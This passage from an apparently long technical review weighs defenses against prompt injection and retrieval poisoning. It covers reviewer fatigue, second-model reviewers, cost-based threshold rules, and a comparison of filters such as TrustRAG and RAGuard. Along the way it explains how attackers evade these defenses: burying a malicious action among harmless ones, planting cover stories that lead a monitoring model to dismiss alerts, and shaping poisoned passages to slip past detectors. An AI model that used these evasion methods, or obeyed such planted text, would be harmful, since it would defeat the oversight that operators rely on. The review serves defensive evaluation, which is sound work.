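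Under the same assumptions, an attacker can exploit reviewers' fatigue. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the filter referred 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with just 50 harmless actions. When it referred 26%, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100 harmless actions, but by about 250 it succeeded as often as under the stricter filter. In RAG, an attacker could presumably do the same by adding many harmless documents full of suspicious phrases to the collection.

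### Do people approve more over time?

There is less evidence that directly concerns human reviewers. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, done by 400 people who had each completed at least ten. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth of reviews and the last. People whose approvals rose the most also tended to cut their comments the most.

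This looks like declining attention. Smaller changes and a general rise in leniency don't fit well as explanations, because the proposed changes did not shrink and approvals of code by human authors fell over the same months in the same projects. But the AI agents were updated during the period and may have written better code, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. The data do not include how many defects reviewers missed. The median time from submission to review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues think reflects growing backlogs more than slower reading.

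Other studies describe the same tendency without measuring its effect on errors. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners reported that they had become less careful with permission requests, clicking through familiar ones and sometimes skipping the review when in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had switched approvals off, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, so nobody reviewed the agent's actions. The reports don't show how often users switch approvals off, because people seldom report sessions in which nothing goes wrong.

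There is some evidence that people approve more as they review more, but none of these studies shows how the chance of missing an attack changes with the number of cases reviewed, which is what Turan's curve describes. Hossain and colleagues' sessions lasted about 20 minutes, too short to show much fatigue. Their participants still missed 24% to 55% of unsafe actions within 12 decisions, which contradicts the curve's starting point of a fresh reviewer who misses nothing. An operator can measure how the miss rate changes over a shift by placing known attacks at random positions in the review queue and comparing early and late results.

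### A second model as the reviewer

A language model doesn't tire and usually answers within seconds, so many designs send doubtful cases to a second model before, or instead of, a person. Results so far are mixed, and some of the apparent gains don't come from the second review.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested a filter on users' prompts, without retrieval. The filter used Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question. A single-threshold version blocked every prompt with a harmfulness score of 0.5 or more. A tiered version blocked only prompts scoring 0.9 or more. For scores from 0.3 to 0.9, the main model wrote an answer, which Jev then checked. Jev checked answers to 79 of 970 prompts, or 8.1%.

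| | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Single threshold at 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Tiers, with second review | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Tiers, without second review | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| Single threshold at 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% |

The tiered version's higher blocking threshold cut refusals of harmless prompts by more than half, as the row without second review shows. The tiered version also answered a few more harmful prompts. The second review blocked 13 answers, seven to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones. A single threshold of 0.765, with no second review, refused as many harmless prompts as the tiered version and answered fewer harmful ones. After the tiers were adjusted as well, they answered slightly fewer harmful prompts than the single threshold (3.9% against 4.6%), but only on the prompts used for the adjustment. In a test on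 held-out prompts, the best tiered setting used no second review.

Jev judged each answer without seeing the question, which may have made its task harder than necessary. Still, the comparison suggests that before adding any kind of reviewer, a team could easily check whether a different threshold would do as well.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, used a much stronger second model, GPT-5.5, to review inputs from three prompt-injection detectors. They referred the inputs with the most uncertain scores first and increased the number until the whole system missed no more than 1% of attacks. They had to refer about 92% of inputs to reach that limit, and the system then blocked 41% to 46% of legitimate inputs.

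One reason is that the detectors were often wrong with high confidence. The larger version of Llama Prompt Guard 2 gave the attacks it missed an average attack probability of only 1.1%. Referring uncertain cases doesn't help with such attacks until nearly everything goes to review. Lan and colleagues also set the reviewer's threshold to avoid misses, and it flagged 98.6% of legitimate inputs in the data they used to set that threshold. Attacks made up 88% of the test inputs, so the referral rate on ordinary traffic could be quite different.

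The size of the queue also depends on which decisions the second model may make. CASCADE's local model could turn a referral into a denial but could not release a request. It judged 90 of the referred requests harmless, 57 of them correctly, and the system kept all 90 in the queue. For every 10,000 requests at the 1% attack rate used above, releasing those the model judged harmless would take about 370 legitimate requests off the queue and let through roughly one more attack.

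Canale tested letting a model close security alerts before an analyst saw them. Two Gemini models each closed about 90% of the false alarms, cutting them from 32.7 a day to about 3. But one model also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected (31%), and the other did so for 17 (44%). The number of closed alerts alone would not show how many attacks were lost this way, because one attack can raise several alerts and is lost only when the model closes all of them.

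Attackers could increase the losses by writing a cover story into text they controlled, such as a note that a debugging tool had approval for an urgent fix. With up to eight attempts, they got the weaker model to dismiss 56% of the attacks it had not dismissed before a cover story was added. A model that reviews retrieved passages also reads text an attacker may have written, and the forged amendment notices in He's experiment are cover stories of the same kind.

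The losses fell sharply when a fixed rule limited which alerts the model could close. In Canale's final design, high-risk alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9. In three simulated environments, the earlier stages detected 127 attacks, and only 25 of them depended on the model's decision. Gemini 4 lost none of these and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new environments, it lost four attacks.

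The quality of the alerts affected the result even more than these limits. In one environment, with the same model, analysts received alerts for 37% of all attacks when a simpler detection method supplied the model's alerts and 67% when the best method did, with 3.3 false alarms a day in both cases.

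## How do an application's costs turn error rates into a decision?

Error rates alone can't show which filter to choose, because refusing a legitimate question does more harm on a hospital ward than in an overnight batch job. An operator can compare filters by assigning a cost to each outcome.

### A price for each outcome

Let M be the cost of one miss, F the cost of one false block and R the cost of one review. Over any period,

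expected cost = misses × M + false blocks × F + reviews × R

With N questions, a base rate b, a miss rate m, a false-block rate f and a share r of questions that go to review, this becomes

expected cost = N × (b × m × M + (1 − b) × f × F + r × R)

The miss rate has to include attacks that reviewers approve, and the false-block rate has to include legitimate questions that they reject. All the rates must be per question, so an operator who has rates per passage needs to convert them first.

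An application's costs can be measured in units other than money. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. Multiplying all the costs by the same positive number changes no decision, so only their ratios matter. The most important of these is the harm ratio, M/F.

### When to block

Suppose a filter estimates the probability p that an item is harmful, and can only pass or block it. Passing the item costs p × M on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × F. Blocking is at least as cheap when

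(1 − p) × F ≤ p × M

which rearranges to

p ≥ F / (M + F) = 1 / (1 + M/F)

This is Elkan's threshold for the case where correct decisions cause no loss. If both errors are equally bad, the filter should block at a probability of 50%. At a harm ratio of 100 it should block at about 1%, and at 5,000 at about 0.02%. A filter may therefore be right to block items that are almost certainly legitimate. Elkan's example is a bank that declines a large card payment even though the customer is probably honest.

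Many filters produce scores that are not reliable probabilities. An operator can then work with the error rates themselves. Catching one more percentage point of attacks is worth up to

(b × M) / ((1 − b) × F)

additional percentage points of false blocks. With one attack per thousand questions, this comes to 0.1 points at a harm ratio of 100 and half a point at 500. Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, uses the same idea to find thresholds, by looking for the points where the ROC curve touches lines whose slopes depend on the costs and the base rate.

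### When to ask a person

The theory of referring doubtful cases comes from work on machines that read printed text. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) minimized the expected cost of such a machine's decisions, or its error rate at a given rejection rate, which is the share of characters it declines to classify. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived the general relation between error rate and rejection rate.

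For a filter with a perfect reviewer, the rule follows from the same kind of comparison as before. A review costs R whatever the item turns out to be. It is cheaper than passing the item when R is less than p × M, and cheaper than blocking it when R is less than (1 − p) × F. The filter should therefore refer items with

R/M < p < 1 − R/F

Such items can exist only if R/M is smaller than 1 − R/F, which means

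R < M × F / (M + F)

If both errors cost 1, the range runs from R to 1 − R, as given in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020). This range is empty unless a review costs less than half as much as an error.

When a miss costs much more than a false block, the limit on R is only slightly below F. Whether reviewers are worth having then depends mostly on how the cost of a review compares with the cost of a false block, and hardly at all on the cost of a miss. If checking a question costs more than wrongly refusing it, the filter should refuse it.

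*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two similar thresholds for a physician who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. Its thresholds allow for an unreliable test, and a filter's thresholds should allow for unreliable reviewers. If reviewers catch a share c of harmful items and release every legitimate one, a referral costs R + p × (1 − c) × M on average, and the range becomes

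R / (c × M) < p < (F − R) / (F + (1 − c) × M)

This range exists only if R is below c × M × F / (M + F).

Reviewers' mistakes greatly lower the upper limit for review. If a miss costs 5,000, a false block 10 and a review 4, a filter with a perfect reviewer should block only items whose probability of harm is above 60%. If the reviewer catches 90% of harmful items, that limit falls to 1.2%. The reviewer then approves one in ten harmful items, so each harmful item referred costs an average of 500 in misses, while wrongly blocking a legitimate item costs only 10. With reviewers who miss 24% of harmful items, the best result in Hossain and colleagues' study of AI agents' actions, the limit would be about 0.5%.

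The true range may be somewhat wider than this formula suggests, because a reviewer's accuracy is not fixed. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* makes this point about medical tests, many of which give a graded result. The best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test, and physicians who treat accuracy as fixed test too little. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that a question is highly suspicious could ask for stronger evidence before approving it.

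### Three filters in three applications

In an invented example, 10 of 10,000 questions are attacks. Filter A stops 99% of attacks and blocks 8% of legitimate questions. Filter B stops 80% of attacks and blocks 0.5% of legitimate questions. Filter C blocks 75% of attacks and 0.2% of legitimate questions. It refers another 20% of attacks and 3% of legitimate questions to human reviewers, who catch 90% of the attacks they see and release all the legitimate questions.

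| | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 0.1 | 2 | 0.7 |
| False blocks | 799 | 50 | 20 |
| Reviews | 0 | 0 | 302 |

The figures for misses, false blocks and reviews are also invented, and are in minutes of staff time. At a company help desk, a miss takes 100 minutes to repair, a false block takes one minute of an employee's time, and a review takes two. In a clinical guidance system, a miss counts as 5,000 minutes, a false block as 10 because a clinician has to look up the guidance by hand, and a review as 4. An overnight job that screens documents has the same figures as the clinical system for misses and reviews, but a false block counts as only one minute because nobody is waiting for an answer.

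| | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help desk | 809 | **250** | 693 | 1,000 |
| Clinical guidance | 8,492 | 10,500 | **4,907** | 50,000 |
| Batch screening | **1,299** | 10,050 | 4,727 | 50,000 |
| Clinical guidance, one attack instead of ten | 8,049 | **1,500** | 1,751 | 5,000 |

Each filter has the lowest total cost in one of the applications, even though its error rates are the same in all of them. At the help desk, filter A stops nearly every attack but reduces the total cost by only a fifth, because its false blocks cost almost as much as the attacks would have.

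The rule for referrals explains why C is the best choice only in the clinical system. Of the 302 questions C refers, two are attacks, so the average probability of harm is about 0.7%. That is below the help desk's blocking threshold of about 1%, and a review there costs more than a false block, so passing all 302 unchecked would be better and would lower C's cost from 693 to 270. The batch job should block them, which would lower C's cost from 4,727 to 2,820. Review is worth its cost only in the clinical system, where blocking the same questions would raise C's cost from 4,907 to 5,697.

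In the last row, where the base rate is one attack in 10,000 questions, B replaces C as the best choice for the clinical system, and A costs more than having no filter. C is better than B only above about 1.4 attacks per 10,000 questions. Few operators could say with confidence whether their own rate is above or below that.

### Estimating the prices

Kumar and Sahaym found no published RAG defense that set its threshold by the harm an error would do in the application. Their experiments used illustrative harm ratios of 1, 5, 10 and 20, and they think whoever governs the system should choose the ratio. Operators usually have to estimate the harm from errors in their own application.

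Human review is the easiest cost to estimate. Hossain and colleagues' participants took a median of 38.6 seconds per case with the full log, which would cost about $0.64 at $60 an hour. That figure excludes the user's waiting time. If a user with a legitimate question gives up before the reviewer decides, the operator pays for the review and the result is still a false block, so referring the question can't be worthwhile.

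Tortorella tried seven sets of costs on a diabetes dataset, and referral was worthwhile under only three of them. In his model, a correct decision earns a benefit that a referred case forgoes. At the highest error costs, the best rule referred 57% of healthy people and 70% of those with diabetes, so an operator who assigns very high costs to errors should expect a very long review queue.

Small differences in the price of a review can decide whether a design makes sense. In one of Srivastava's invented examples, a person approves every refund that an AI system proposes. Each case saves $2.00 in handling, costs $1.80 to review and leaves an expected loss of $0.30 from errors the reviewer misses. The company therefore loses $0.10 per case on average, and hiring more reviewers only increases the number of cases handled at a loss.

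The formula above leaves out computation, which an operator can add as a cost per question. Kumar and Sahaym's measurements on a desktop processor imply that 10,000 questions would take 4 seconds with DRS, 21 minutes with TrustRAG's clustering step, 84 minutes with a perplexity filter and 20 hours with a contradiction check. The contradiction check might suit an overnight job with enough processors, but not a user waiting for an answer.

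Language models used as filters can cost more than the attacks they prevent. Checking ten pages for each of 10,000 questions would cost about $18 with Chen and colleagues' small model and at least $1,895 with a frontier model, at the prices they reported for screening web pages. The attacks on the invented help desk would do only $1,000 of damage if a minute of staff time costs $1. Retrieved passages are usually shorter than web pages, so screening them would probably cost less.

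The harm assigned to a miss should depend on where the evaluator counts it. In the agent-memory experiment described earlier, the agent obeyed a planted instruction only about a quarter of the times the instruction reached the context. A miss counted at the context should therefore get about a quarter of the weight of an obeyed instruction. The harm of a false block depends on what the user does next. Someone who rephrases the question loses a minute, while someone who acts without the information may make a serious mistake. Following up a sample of blocked questions would show how common each response is.

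Elkan warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A dataset of loan applicants came with a cost of 5 for approving a bad customer, 1 for refusing a good one and 0 for correct decisions. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whether the customer was good or bad. If the bank approves one good and one bad customer and refuses one of each, it loses 4. If it approves four good customers, it gains 4. The two results differ by 8, but the cost table gives a difference of 6.

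The formula in this section also sets the cost of every correct decision to zero. The resulting error cancels out when filters are compared on the same questions, but the totals do not show what the operator gained or lost, and comparing them between different kinds of traffic can mislead. Counting the same thing twice is a more damaging mistake. If a correct answer saves an analyst $5, the operator can record either a $5 gain when the filter passes the question or a $5 cost when it blocks it. Recording both would make a false block look twice as expensive as it is.

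The cost of an error can also vary within one application, although Kumar and Sahaym's rule assumes that it doesn't. In Elkan's example of card payments, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount. With the other figures in that example, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%. Similarly, a building-code assistant could use a lower blocking threshold for questions about fire escapes than for questions about application forms. Elkan notes in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001) that when costs differ from case to case, they have to be estimated along with the probabilities. Sorting questions into a few categories with separate costs would be a practical compromise.

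### Who bears each cost

The operator pays for reviewers and computation, but false blocks mostly waste users' time, and a miss may injure someone who has never used the system, such as a person escaping down a stair that a builder made too narrow. An operator that considers only its own budget can therefore choose the wrong filter.

The clinical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a false block wastes 10 minutes, but only one of them is the operator's. The operator's figures are then the same as the batch job's, and filter A looks like it wastes the least time. Counting everyone's time, A wastes 8,492 minutes and C only 4,907. If the operator instead counts false blocks in full but loses only 100 of the 5,000 minutes wasted by a miss, filter B looks best, although it wastes 10,500 minutes of everyone's time.

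Adding up costs also hides how they are distributed. Fifty false blocks spread over a thousand employees are a nuisance. If all fifty fall on the three people who work on network security, those people will probably stop using the system, which costs more than fifty times as much as one false block.

### Harms that should have a limit instead of a price

If every error has a fixed cost, preventing enough false blocks can justify any miss. When a miss costs 5,000 and a false block costs 10, preventing 501 false blocks justifies one more miss. That may be reasonable if the miss only means finding and correcting a wrong answer. If it means that a patient receives a fatal dose, many people would reject the trade however many false blocks it prevented. For such harms, an operator can set a limit and choose the lowest-cost filter that stays within it.

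Srivastava's framework uses both kinds of rule. Vetoes apply before anything else, and where an organization's policy requires it, a proposed system must also keep its expected yearly loss below a fixed amount. No projected benefit can offset a failure. If A is the permitted loss, N the number of actions a year, q the share that are unsafe and l the loss from each one that gets through, the controls must stop at least

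1 − A / (N × q × l)

of the unsafe actions.

In his invented comparison of six designs for handling refunds, the most valuable design uses automated checks and escalates some cases. It is worth about $2.01 million a year but fails because its expected loss of $333,033 is 11% above the $300,000 limit. Cutting the volume from 1,644 cases a day to 1,400 would reduce the expected loss to $283,605, and the design would pass.

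Under this limit, the lower volume reduces the expected loss by about $49,000, but it reduces the net value, which already accounts for that loss, by about $298,000. If the loss were only money, the limit would not be worth its cost. It makes sense if the estimated loss leaves something out, such as harm to customers or the risk of a disastrous year. Whether a design passes also still depends on the cost of each unsafe refund. If that cost is $100 instead of $200, the most valuable design passes at full volume.

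Setting a limit on misses differs from setting a very high price for them, because a limit can lead to a choice that no price would. Suppose the help desk allows at most one expected miss per 10,000 questions. That rules out filter B, and C is the cheaper of the remaining two. But if the help desk's other prices stay the same, C is never the cheapest of the three at any price for a miss. B is cheapest when a miss is priced below about 394, and A is cheapest above that.

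Whoever sets the limit should specify whether it applies to the average number of misses or to the chance of any miss. Filter C misses an average of 0.7 of the ten attacks, but if it fails on each attack independently, there is a 52% chance that it misses at least one. That chance is 10% for A and 89% for B. A limit of zero would rule out all three filters, and the only remaining option would be to refuse every question. When a single failure would be unacceptable, restricting what the system may do is more practical. For instance, a clinical assistant could be allowed to show doses only from an approved table.

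False blocks can need a limit too. A hospital might decide that the system must never hold an emergency question for review, because an answer that arrives ten minutes later may be useless.

### When nobody knows the prices

An operator rarely needs exact prices. It is enough to know the range of harm ratios in which each filter is cheapest, which one can find by trying all plausible values. For the three filters above, with ten attacks in 10,000 questions, the ranges are:

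| Cost of a review | B is cheapest | C is cheapest | A is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 false blocks | Harm ratio below 70 | 70 to 1,098 | Above 1,098 |
| 1 false block | Below 209 | 209 to 796 | Above 796 |
| 2 false blocks | Below 394 | Never | Above 394 |

People who disagree about whether a miss is 250 or 750 times as bad as a false block can still agree on filter C if a review is no worse than a false block. If a review is twice as bad as a false block, they need to settle the disagreement before choosing a filter. With one attack instead of ten, the miss-to-false-block ratios at which the choice of filter changes are roughly ten times as high, so the operator should also vary the base rate of attacks.

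C can be the cheapest of the three even when a review costs slightly more than a false block, although under the rule above, no question should then go to review. C is a better detector than the other two at these prices, and it would cost even less without human review.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) limits referrals instead of relying on known error costs. Its method sets a maximum referral rate for each of the two classes, which for a filter would be attacks and legitimate questions, and then chooses the thresholds that give the largest area under the ROC curve. An organization can set these maximums based on its staff and budget.

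Limiting only the overall referral rate works less well when one class is rare. With an overall limit of 10% and equal error costs, an earlier method referred 30% of the rare class in a shellfish dataset, while Guan and colleagues' method referred 9%. In a filter, the first result would leave three in ten attacks to reviewers' judgment. Even with separate limits for each class, someone still has to weigh the costs to decide how many attacks and how many legitimate questions reviewers should see.

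### When scores are not probabilities

The threshold rules work only if the scores match the actual rates of harm, for example if about 1% of items scored 0.01 are harmful. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, advises against using Chow's rule when the scores are estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that errors in the probabilities prevent the rule from giving the best balance between mistakes and referrals, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

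One common source of error is a test set with far more attacks than real traffic. Elkan gives a correction for this, which is easiest to apply to odds. If the base rate was b in the training data and is b′ in use, then

correct odds = odds from the score × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

Suppose half the training examples were attacks and the filter gives a question a score of 0.9, which means odds of 9 to 1 that it is an attack. If one real question in a thousand is an attack, the correct odds are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. The help desk should let this question through because its threshold is about 1%, but the batch job should block it because its threshold is lower.

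The correction assumes that only the mix of attacks and legitimate questions has changed, and that both still look the same as they did in training. Attackers have a strong incentive to break that assumption by changing their attacks. When Kumar and Sahaym adjusted their scorer for a different base rate, the adjustment made no difference on medical and financial documents and increased the total harm on legal ones.

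Their experiments also show that a threshold can follow the cost rule exactly and still be useless. On the padded medical passages described earlier, a threshold of 1/(1 + M/F) missed nearly everything, just as a plain threshold of 0.5 did. In 10 of the 21 tests where the harm ratio was not 1, switching from 0.5 to the cost-based threshold changed no decision, because nearly all the scores in those tests were close to 0 or 1.

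The scores don't have to be accurate everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that the decision depends only on which side of a threshold the probability lies. If the filter should block above 80%, it doesn't matter whether an item's probability is 88% or 96%. A filter can also rank items correctly but give probabilities that are too extreme. Elkan describes this as typical of naive Bayes, a simple statistical method, and recommends finding a suitable threshold by experiment in such cases.

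An operator can choose a threshold by running the filter on labeled questions, computing the expected cost at many thresholds and picking the one with the lowest cost. If the filter can also refer cases to human review, the operator searches over pairs of thresholds. If attacks are overrepresented in the labeled set, the operator should calculate the miss and false-block rates separately and combine them using the base rate of attacks expected in practice. According to Guan and colleagues, methods that choose thresholds from the ROC curve have done better than Chow's rule on real data. These methods still need labeled questions that resemble the ones the filter will face. They need many such questions when the harm ratio is high, because a few missed attacks can then determine which threshold has the lowest estimated cost.

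## Does the choice of metric change which filters look acceptable?

An operator who can't test every filter will start from published results, but different metrics can rank the same filters differently. This happens with metrics that score answers, partly because, as *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* points out, a refusal lowers the attack success rate exactly as a correct answer does. It also happens with metrics that score a filter's own decisions, because a filter can have a very low miss rate or a high AUROC and still be unusable at the threshold where it runs.

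### Ten defenses on the same passages

The most direct evidence for RAG comes from Kumar and Sahaym's October 2026 study, because it ran ten defenses on identical sets of retrieved passages. It used four collections (general knowledge, medical abstracts, financial reports and contracts) with 21,000 to 33,530 documents each. For each collection, they planted poisoned passages aimed at 100 questions. They used 60 questions for training and setting thresholds, and 40 for the test. A retriever fetched ten candidate passages per question, and each defense decided which to keep.

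Seven of the defenses are published filters. The other three are Kumar and Sahaym's own scorer, run at three thresholds. The scorer, a small neural network, estimates the probability that a passage is poisoned. They don't recommend it as a defense, and an attacker who tuned passages against it got 97.7% of them through. They included it because they could change its inputs and see what its decisions depended on.

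Published evaluations do not report enough to make this comparison. Of the 21 that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, only one reported any measure of ranking, and 12 gave no false-block rate at the threshold in use.

The study is small, though. It used one retriever, and with 40 questions per test, many differences are uncertain. On legal text, for example, RAGuard blocked 4.9 percentage points more clean passages than the authors' scorer did at a threshold of 0.5, but the 95% interval runs from 5.8 points fewer to 15.5 points more. Kumar and Sahaym also rewrote the seven published filters, so some results may reflect their versions rather than the originals.

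They made one such mistake in an earlier draft. Their version of DRS, which looks for passages whose embeddings deviate from those of clean passages in unusual directions, missed almost no poisoned medical passages, but only because it blocked nearly everything, including 94.5% of the clean passages. They had fitted it to too few documents. The corrected version missed 70.0% of the poisoned passages and blocked 3.5% of the clean ones, so it would look worse than the broken version to anyone who compared only miss rates.

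### Three ways to rank the filters

The table gives the results on financial text. The last column shows how many poisoned passages each filter would miss if its threshold were set to block exactly 5% of clean passages.

| Filter | Poisoned passages missed | Clean passages blocked | Missed at a 5% false-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.9% | 66.5% | No score |
| Kumar and Sahaym's scorer | 2.5% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
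| RAGDefender | 8.1% | 11.9% | No score |
| RAGuard | 14.6% | 10.4% | 30.9% |
| Duplicate filter | 78.8% | 15.0% | No score |
| DRS | 83.3% | 9.4% | 90.4% |
| Contradiction check | 96.1% | 53.2% | No score |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 0.5% | 100% |

TrustRAG's first stage, a clustering step, is the best filter by miss rate alone. But it blocks two thirds of the clean passages, so a question with five clean passages would keep fewer than two of them on average. RAGDefender, which also looks for groups of similar passages, misses more poisoned passages but blocks far fewer clean ones. If one retrieved passage in a hundred were poisoned, TrustRAG's first stage would be better than RAGDefender only if a miss were about 750 times as harmful as a false block.

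On medical text, TrustRAG's first stage missed nothing and blocked only 1.4% of clean passages. Its miss rates on the two collections differ by less than one percentage point, so they don't show that the filter suits one collection but not the other. Its average false-block rate over all four collections, 24.4%, does not represent either of these two well.

A filter's false-block rate can differ widely from its designer's target, so the target isn't a safe substitute for measurement. DRS and the perplexity filter both use thresholds meant to block 1% of clean passages, but over the four collections the perplexity filter blocked 0.3% and DRS blocked 10.3%.

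Comparing filters at their own thresholds also mixes how well a filter separates poisoned from clean passages with how strict its designers chose to make it. Comparing them at the same false-block rate removes the difference in strictness. RAGuard's miss rate on financial text doubles when it may block only 5% of clean passages instead of 10.4%. On general-knowledge text, matching the rates reverses the ranking of DRS and the perplexity filter. At their own thresholds, DRS missed 85.4% of poisoned passages and the perplexity filter missed all of them. At a 5% false-block rate, DRS missed 97.0% and the perplexity filter 80.9%. Both are poor filters there, but DRS looked better at its own threshold only because it blocked 15.4% of clean passages.

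TrustRAG, RAGDefender and the duplicate filter can't be matched in this way because they output only "keep" or "discard". An evaluator can instead set a scoring filter's threshold so that the filter blocks the same share of clean passages as TrustRAG does.

Results at a matched false-block rate tend to make filters look better than they would in use, because the evaluator usually picks the threshold after seeing the test data, while an operator has to pick it in advance. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which tests detectors on the text that software tools return to AI agents, says this is true of its own figures. A 5% false-block rate per passage is also lenient, given how many questions would lose at least one good passage.

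### A filter that leaves nothing

Kumar and Sahaym also ran the original code for TrustRAG's first stage on the passages released with PoisonedRAG. Each of the 100 questions had five planted passages, and the retriever passed its top five results to the filter. For 86 questions, all five results were planted. TrustRAG removed 99.0% of the planted passages overall and returned an empty context for 84 questions.

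Most of those decisions were correct, because there were no good passages to keep. But the user still gets either a refusal or an answer from the model's memory, and neither the miss rate nor the false-block rate measures that. An evaluation could measure it by reporting the share of questions with at least one clean passage left in the context.

The filter did much better with ten candidates, five clean and five planted. It removed 99.6% of the planted passages and 12.2% of the clean ones, so most questions would have had something left to answer from. The removal rates for planted passages are nearly identical in the two tests, but an operator who looked at the passages that remained would see that the system should retrieve more before filtering.

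### The question inside the poisoned passage

Filters can also look good because the test makes poisoned passages easy to recognize. PoisonedRAG's released code puts the target question at the start of every planted passage, which helps the retriever find it. Kumar and Sahaym measure how often a set of poisoned passages contains the question word for word. They call this "containment", but it doesn't measure whether an attack is stopped, so "question inclusion" is a clearer name.

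Legitimate documents seldom repeat a user's question exactly, so poisoned passages that include the question are easy to detect. On the general-knowledge collection, a trivial detector that mostly checked for the question caught every poisoned passage and blocked 2.5% of clean ones. RAGuard, a much more elaborate filter, missed 19.1% of poisoned passages and blocked 6.5% of clean ones.

Kumar and Sahaym tested how much the filters relied on this cue by deleting the question from the same passages and changing nothing else. The retriever still found 93% of the passages, down from 99%.

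| | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| RAGuard, AUROC | 0.953 | 0.758 |
| RAGuard, poisoned passages missed | 19.1% | 76.3% |
| RAGuard, clean passages blocked | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| RAGuard, missed at a 5% false-block rate | 21.6% | 79.6% |
| RAGDefender, poisoned passages missed | 4.5% | 17.2% |
| TrustRAG's first stage, poisoned passages missed | 0% | 7.0% |

RAGuard's ranking and decisions both got much worse, while its false-block rate hardly changed. TrustRAG and RAGDefender worsened less, but they look for groups of similar passages, and this attack plants five similar passages per question. This similarity is another regular feature of the test data, and deleting the question does not remove it.

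Eight of the 21 surveyed evaluations used poisoned passages that contained the question. Another five used passages that stood out by their length or by repeating a fragment of text. In one of those five, a detector that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.999. Two evaluations built the poison another way, and Kumar and Sahaym could not determine how the remaining six built it. Only three evaluations tested the defense with the question removed, and those three reported attack success at a single threshold and did not report false blocks.

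None of this makes RAGuard's original result wrong. Attackers who run the published code will include the question in their passages, and in a collection of millions of documents, passages without it would probably be harder to retrieve. But a 19.1% miss rate measured on passages that contain the question is weak evidence of the miss rate against attackers who write their own.

### Good ranking, bad decisions

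AUROC showed some sign of the problem when the question was deleted, but it can also stay high when a filter stops blocking poisoned passages. Suppose clean passages score between 0.001 and 0.01, poisoned ones score 0.99, and the threshold is 0.5. If the poisoned passages' scores all drop to 0.05, they still rank above every clean passage, so AUROC remains 1, but the filter lets them all through because they are now below the threshold.

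Kumar and Sahaym's own scorer had a similar problem on the padded medical passages described earlier, where it missed 98.6% at its threshold despite an AUROC of 0.953. It had made no mistakes before the padding, but the poisoned passages were then only about 40 words long, far shorter than the clean ones, and a detector that looked only at length made no mistakes either. A perfect score on such a test can't show whether a filter uses anything besides length. When Kumar and Sahaym padded the passages with shuffled words to check the test set, the share of planted passages that reached the model's context rose from zero to 94%.

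The scorer had learned to treat short passages as poisoned and long ones as safe. Its other inputs still ranked most of the padded passages above the clean ones, but the padded passages' length pulled their scores below the threshold. Kumar and Sahaym confirmed this by training the scorer without its length input, after which it missed only 2.6% of the padded passages and blocked 0.6% of the clean ones. A set of decision trees trained on all the original inputs, including length, missed none. So the failure came from how this scorer used length, and other filters may not share it.

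The same check, which replaced ordinary prose padding with shuffled words, gave mixed results for the published filters. TrustRAG's first stage went from missing no poisoned passages to missing 82.7% of them. RAGuard and the perplexity filter missed none, although both had missed many with ordinary prose. Kumar and Sahaym had attributed the perplexity filter's failure to length in an earlier draft, but they withdrew that claim after the failure disappeared with shuffled words.

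Lowering the threshold can only partly fix this kind of failure. In the version with ordinary prose, Kumar and Sahaym set a new threshold from the scores of held-out clean passages, as an operator would have to. The scorer's miss rate fell from 98.3% to 75.0%, and its false-block rate rose by about 1.5 percentage points.

Removing both the length difference and the question from the medical passages lowered the scorer's AUROC to about 0.5, which is no better than chance, so changing the threshold would not help. The miss rate was 100%, about the same as in the length test. However, the retriever found only 18% of these passages, so at most 18% reached the context, compared with 94% in the length test. The two failures look equally bad by miss rate, but this one is much less serious when measured by how many planted passages reach the model.

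Document length can also make a threshold unsuitable. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector for instructions hidden in emails and other documents. It divides each document into overlapping windows and flags the document if it flags any window. If each window has a 1% false-positive rate and errors are independent, a harmless 2,000-word document with 402 windows has a 98% chance of being falsely flagged. The detector still had an AUROC of 0.9978 on documents of that length. Neither AUROC nor a test on short emails would have shown that it needed a stricter threshold for long documents.

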